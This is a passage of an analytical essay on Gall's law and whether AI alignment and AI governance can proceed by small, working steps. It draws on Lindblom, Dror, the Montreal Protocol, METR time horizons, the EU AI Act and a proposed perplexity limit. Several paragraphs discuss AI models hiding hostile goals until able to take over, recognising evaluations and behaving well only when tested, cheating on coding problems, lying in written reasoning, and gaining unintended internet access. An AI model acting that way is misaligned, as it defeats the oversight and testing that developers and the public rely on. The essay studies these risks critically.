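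People sometimes succeed on the first try. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, gives the moon landing as an example, and says that people manage this by first working in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Apollo 10 took a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months before Apollo 11 landed. This looks like Gall's law in practice. The rehearsal worked because engineers understood how it differed from the landing, and Carlsmith recognises that the worry about AI is that researchers may not get a close enough rehearsal.

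### How much carries over

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who was working on AI alignment at OpenAI, rejects the sharp division into Before and After. Barak (2025) argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that capabilities have grown continuously so far, and he expects that to continue. Developers would then see many failures of increasing seriousness before any that could kill everyone. For Bob to surprise them, a long series of Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else.

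Even if capabilities rise smoothly, developers may lack direct evidence about the most dangerous systems. Suppose that AI systems with hostile goals learn to hide them reliably at capability level 50 but could take over only at level 90. Developers could then study hostile systems only up to level 50. A commenter on Barak's post raises a similar scenario, which Barak thinks unlikely because a system at level 50 would have to wait patiently for a successor to act. That doubt is reasonable, but it depends on the systems' goals, which the tests were supposed to reveal.

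The two positions are closer than their tone suggests. Christiano, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, complains that Yudkowsky confuses having one critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. In the post, Yudkowsky accepts that earlier space probes taught engineers a lot, but says they had not learned enough to save the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. Sam Marks, another participant, thinks that work on weaker AI systems could substantially change the probability of catastrophe. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems still holds for strong ones, which in the earlier example means whether a bad method passes its tests 80% of the time or 20%.

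Neither side has measured how much AI behavior differs between testing and use. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that ordinary training might be enough to keep an AI following instructions even with vastly more power, but "plausibly" is a modest claim when the consequences of being wrong are so severe. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons to expect a gap between testing and use, but we can't infer its size for AI from the space probes.

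Barak's view fits some faults well. Suppose a company discovers that a model in training has gained internet access that nobody meant to give it. The company pauses training, cuts the connection and tests the new barrier before it resumes. Iterative design would probably work here, even though the fault is fairly serious. Some safety features can be added late, since cutting a connection is much easier than changing a model's goals.

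But iteration works best on faults like this, because the company stays in control and somebody sees the fault. An emergency stop doesn't help against a failure that nobody detects, because someone has to order the stop. Some models also show signs of recognising when developers are evaluating them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Visible failures also help only if people respond to them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that clear warnings are unlikely and that developers have already had plenty of unclear ones, including Claude models that cheated on coding problems. Barak, too, accepts that people might "explain away" a series of failures and end up in a very bad situation.

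Hendrycks's advice to scale up cautiously therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Another commenter on Barak's post proposes that no one build more capable models until the current ones fail almost none of their safety tests and almost never lie in their written reasoning or delete a user's whole codebase. This standard is demanding, but it is close to what Gall's law requires, since the law recommends extending a simple system that *works*. A company that knows its current model is unsafe cannot cite Gall to defend scaling it up.

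## Governing AI: small first steps or institutions designed whole

Somebody has to write and enforce a rule for when AI developers must stop. People disagree about whether to begin with a few narrow rules or a complete institution. Political scientists had much the same argument before Gall wrote his book.

### Muddling through

In 1959 Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, published "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", the classic case for incrementalism. It contrasts two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials rank their values, list every policy that might serve them, predict the results and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. In the "branch" method, officials compare a few policies close to the present one, adopt one, see what happens and adjust it. An official in charge of inflation, for example, cannot say in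 the abstract how much unemployment stable prices are worth, but can choose between two budgets that differ slightly in their effects on both.

Officials who take small steps need only modest predictions, can use evidence from earlier steps to plan the next, and can correct an error before it grows. Lindblom also relied on politics to catch what officials overlook because, as *Assessing incrementalism* summarises his view, every important interest has a "watchdog" that will object.

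Lindblom's incrementalism is the closest idea in policy theory to Gall's law, but the two differ on what to do when a complex system fails. Gall advises starting over with a simple system, while Lindblom would have people adjust the existing one, however complicated it is.

Few arguments about AI governance come from Gall directly. Hendrycks and Woodside quote him on building AI systems, not on governing them, and Judge applied his ideas to international organisations in 1980. Two essays, Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won’t Fix AI’s Global Governance Gaps* and Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, make similar arguments for narrow first steps without naming him. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, bases its advice to build adaptive institutions on complexity science.

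### When small steps are not enough

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, answered Lindblom in 1964, in an article that Aguilar Villanueva (1992) reprinted in the anthology *La hechura de las políticas*. Dror thought that small steps suffice only under three conditions, all of which must hold:

- Present policy is satisfactory enough that slight improvements will do.
- The problem does not change much.
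- The means of dealing with it do not change much either.

Racial segregation in the United States did not meet the first condition, because once people found it unacceptable, a slightly milder version would not have been acceptable either. Some problems of the New Deal were so new that there was no earlier policy to adjust. Armies that improve by small steps while weapons change end up prepared for the previous war instead of the next one. Dror also distrusted Lindblom's use of agreement as the test of a good policy, since in unfamiliar conditions people can agree on a disastrous policy out of ignorance.

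Some AI policy meets these conditions fairly well. Regulators of medical devices already deal with software, so they can extend their rules to a program that reads X-rays. Regulators have much less to build on for a general model that might help one user with homework and another with a cyberattack. The problem also changes quickly, and so do the means of dealing with it, since researchers are developing new ways to check whether a country is keeping an AI agreement.

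Rapid change also makes the forecasts behind a large design less reliable, so it isn't by itself a reason to design a whole institution at once. Dror saw this, and proposed that officials first decide whether a problem calls for minimum risk or for innovation. They would use Lindblom's method of small steps to minimize risk, and study bolder options, up to a deadline, when they needed innovation. This is hard to apply to AI because a small step may itself be the risky choice, particularly if the first serious failure could be irreparable.

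In *Nonincremental Policy Making*, Paul Schulman (1975) objected that some policies are indivisible, and took the American crewed space programme as his example. Half the money for Apollo would not have bought half a Moon landing. The publisher's description of his later book describes the general problem as a mismatch between the scale an objective requires and the resources people commit to it. This is a threshold effect, in which effort below a certain size achieves little or nothing.

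Apollo counts more against Lindblom than against Gall, because it shows that people can commit to a large goal all at once and still build the system for it in stages. When President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had about 15 minutes of experience of crewed space flight. The engineers still flew one astronaut at a time in Mercury and two in Gemini before they sent three in Apollo.

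Some proposals for governing AI have little effect until most of the relevant countries join. Suppose four countries could each build a catastrophic AI system. Each country outside a treaty has an independent 50% chance of building one, and members never do. With no members, the chance that at least one country builds the system is about 94%. The first country to join lowers it to 88%, the second to 75%, the third to 50% and the fourth to zero. Judged by its results, the treaty looks close to useless until it is nearly complete. A shared register of AI accidents can be useful with only two members, because they can learn from each other's reports.

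### How the ozone treaty grew

In the treaty example, early members matter mainly if they make the others more likely to join. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how a treaty can make that happen.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a convention in 1985 that committed them to cooperate but not to cut anything. At Montreal in 1987, they agreed that industrial countries would freeze their consumption of five CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, with ten more years for developing countries. Even with these cuts, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising. In 1990 they agreed to phase the CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their date forward to 1996.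 By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal agreement.

The cuts began modestly, but the negotiators had planned for them to grow. Scientific panels had to review the evidence at least every four years. Members could tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without each country ratifying the change, and a two-thirds vote was enough if they failed to reach consensus. To address the threshold problem, members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined.

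Whether the Montreal Protocol supports Gall's law depends on what counts as working. The 1987 version did not protect the ozone layer, but it provided a working process for measuring consumption, setting limits and revising them, and that process later grew.

The Montreal Protocol's growth also had a drawback. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the protocol encouraged a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016, in Kigali (the paper gives 2015). A body responsible for both ozone and climate might have acted sooner.

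People remember the Montreal Protocol partly because it succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also began modestly, with no system for checking compliance. Talks to add one collapsed in 2001, and it still has none. CFCs were also an easier problem than AI. Countries could measure them in tonnes, chemical companies could sell substitutes, and the chemistry of the atmosphere did not change during the negotiations. AI has no agreed unit of measurement, and the countries that lead in it mostly want more of it.

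### One central body or many narrow rules

The Stanford essay proposes "minimum viable progress", an idea modeled on the start-up practice of launching the smallest useful product and then improving it. Its author represented South Korea at the United Nations talks on cybersecurity. Those talks began in 1998, took until 2015 to establish that international law applies in cyberspace, and split into two rival groups after a failed round in 2017. Meanwhile, a UN forum on vehicle regulations took up the cybersecurity of cars in 2018 and approved a binding standard, UNR-155, in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, and the forum later extended it to motorcycles and scooters.

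This is a good example of extending a system that already works, since the forum had been setting vehicle standards for decades. It is a less fair comparison of small steps with large frameworks, because carmakers want one standard so they can sell everywhere, while governments at the cyber talks were discussing limits on their own weapons. The essay acknowledges that the two bodies had different missions. A narrow rule may succeed because it is narrow, or because negotiators left out the part countries disagree on.

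Cihon and colleagues find three advantages in a central body: it can settle conflicts between rules, spare poorer countries the cost of attending dozens of meetings, and influence governments well beyond its own field. Their main example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching them.

But central bodies take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. A central body may also be brittle, because companies need to capture only one institution, and a bad structure is hard to change once countries have joined. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a poor design could be worse than having many separate bodies. They suggest periodic renegotiation,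 rules that expire unless members renew them, and expansion by modules.

The WTO's history fits Gall's law better than it supports designing such a body whole. After the Second World War, governments drafted a charter for an ambitious International Trade Organization, but it never came into force. The tariff agreement of 1947, which they had meant as a stopgap, lasted and grew into the WTO, though that took until 1995, almost half a century.

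Leicht thinks that a treaty made in advance is nearly impossible for AI, whatever its size. He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, that inspections would expose secrets that the leading powers guard closely, and that smaller countries have no leverage. He adds that governments would change their minds during the negotiations. Talks that began with deepfakes and copyright might end with national security, and new people with different priorities would reopen every compromise.

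He expects each agreement to follow a shock and cover one narrow danger. His models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which countries signed only when the arms race had become too expensive, and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. He therefore thinks experts should prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting.

This advice is practical, and better than hoping for good drafting in a rush. But it depends on a shock large enough to make governments act and small enough to survive. A narrow agreement also doesn't expand automatically. The Iran agreement did not last, as Leicht acknowledges, and the naval treaty capped the number of battleships but not cruisers, so the navies kept competing to build cruisers.

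### Ten doublings

Slowness looks like the main weakness of an incremental approach to governing AI. LaForge and colleagues call the problem a "timescale mismatch", because law changes in increments while AI improves exponentially.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Public models now have time horizons of up to about 27 hours, though a model may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would.

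Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, horizons grow over *t* months by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6:

| Time between revisions of a rule | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 102 times |
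| 3 years | 10 | 1,024 times |

After three years, a horizon of 27 hours would become about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for the whole series, which would mean about 330-fold and 48-fold growth over three years. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a doubling time 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months would still change the thousandfold growth to about 550-fold or 2,200-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain than the doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) discussed an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

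A thousandfold longer time horizon would not make a model a thousand times as dangerous. The horizon doesn't account for what the model can access, who is using it or what safeguards surround it. It is also measured mainly on tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse where judgment matters. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026). The danger could also rise sharply with little change in the horizon, for example if a model becomes just capable enough to carry out the last difficult step of an attack.

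The calculation shows how quickly a rule could go out of date if it depends on what models can do. This is a stronger argument against slow steps than against small ones. Lindblom argued in 1979 that a rapid series of small changes can alter policy faster than an occasional large one. A comprehensive treaty that members reopen every ten years would fall further out of date between revisions than a narrow rule that a regulator revises every six months.

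But governments probably can't move that fast. They took almost three years to tighten the Montreal Protocol for the first time, long enough for about nine doublings at the present pace. The alternative is to write rules that need less revision. A law could require companies to show that their safeguards match whatever their models can do, and leave the tests to a technical body. But the law would then be vaguer and the body more powerful, which would give companies more reason to capture it.

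### The European Union's postponement

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, is the largest attempt to regulate AI with one comprehensive law. Its most elaborate part covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. It requires companies to manage risks, check their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. Before most of these duties had begun, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

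The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake naked images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) that the ban had taken effect on 2 December, just over four months after the amendment came into force.

These events seem at first to support Gall's law. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, its official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late and many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the duties. It also wanted to reduce costs for companies. A system with many parts could not start because some were missing, while a ban needed few new parts and was added to a list of prohibited uses already in force.

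Politics explains the same events about as well. Technology companies had lobbied for a delay, European leaders were worried about falling behind, and the American government opposed the Act. Leicht, writing before the postponement, thought American pressure on such laws had been somewhat successful. The ban followed public outrage in early 2026 over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the apps.

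The case is also too recent to settle much. Most of the high-risk duties have not started, and the ban has been in force for only a few days. The EU also borrowed much of the high-risk system from product-safety rules that already apply to machines and medical devices, so it did not design the system entirely from scratch. If the standards are ready in 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, politics will be the better explanation for the delay. If the duties start on time and companies comply, Gall's claim that such systems "cannot be made to work" will look weaker.

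### A simple yardstick for capability limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing it had adequate safeguards. *The Next Web* reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested the yardstick Altman and Brockman propose, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

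Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little compute, and researchers have used it for decades.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Evidence for the first objection dates from 2022, when Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, although those models could do very little useful work.

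A company could game the limit fairly easily too, by making a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but not much worse at anything else. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of text, so a company close to the limit would have good reason to do more of it.

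Altman and Brockman's plan resembles what Gall recommends, since it starts simple and changes its limits as people learn. But Gall's simple system has to work, and a limit doesn't work if companies can satisfy it without restraining their models. Revising the limit later may not be enough if companies have already shifted their research towards whatever it doesn't measure.

Publishing the figures may be a better first step than enforcing a limit. Companies could report several measures, and outside researchers could check which of them best predict dangerous abilities before anyone bases a limit on one. Figures from two companies are useful even if no others publish theirs, but a limit may achieve very little if one leading company ignores it.
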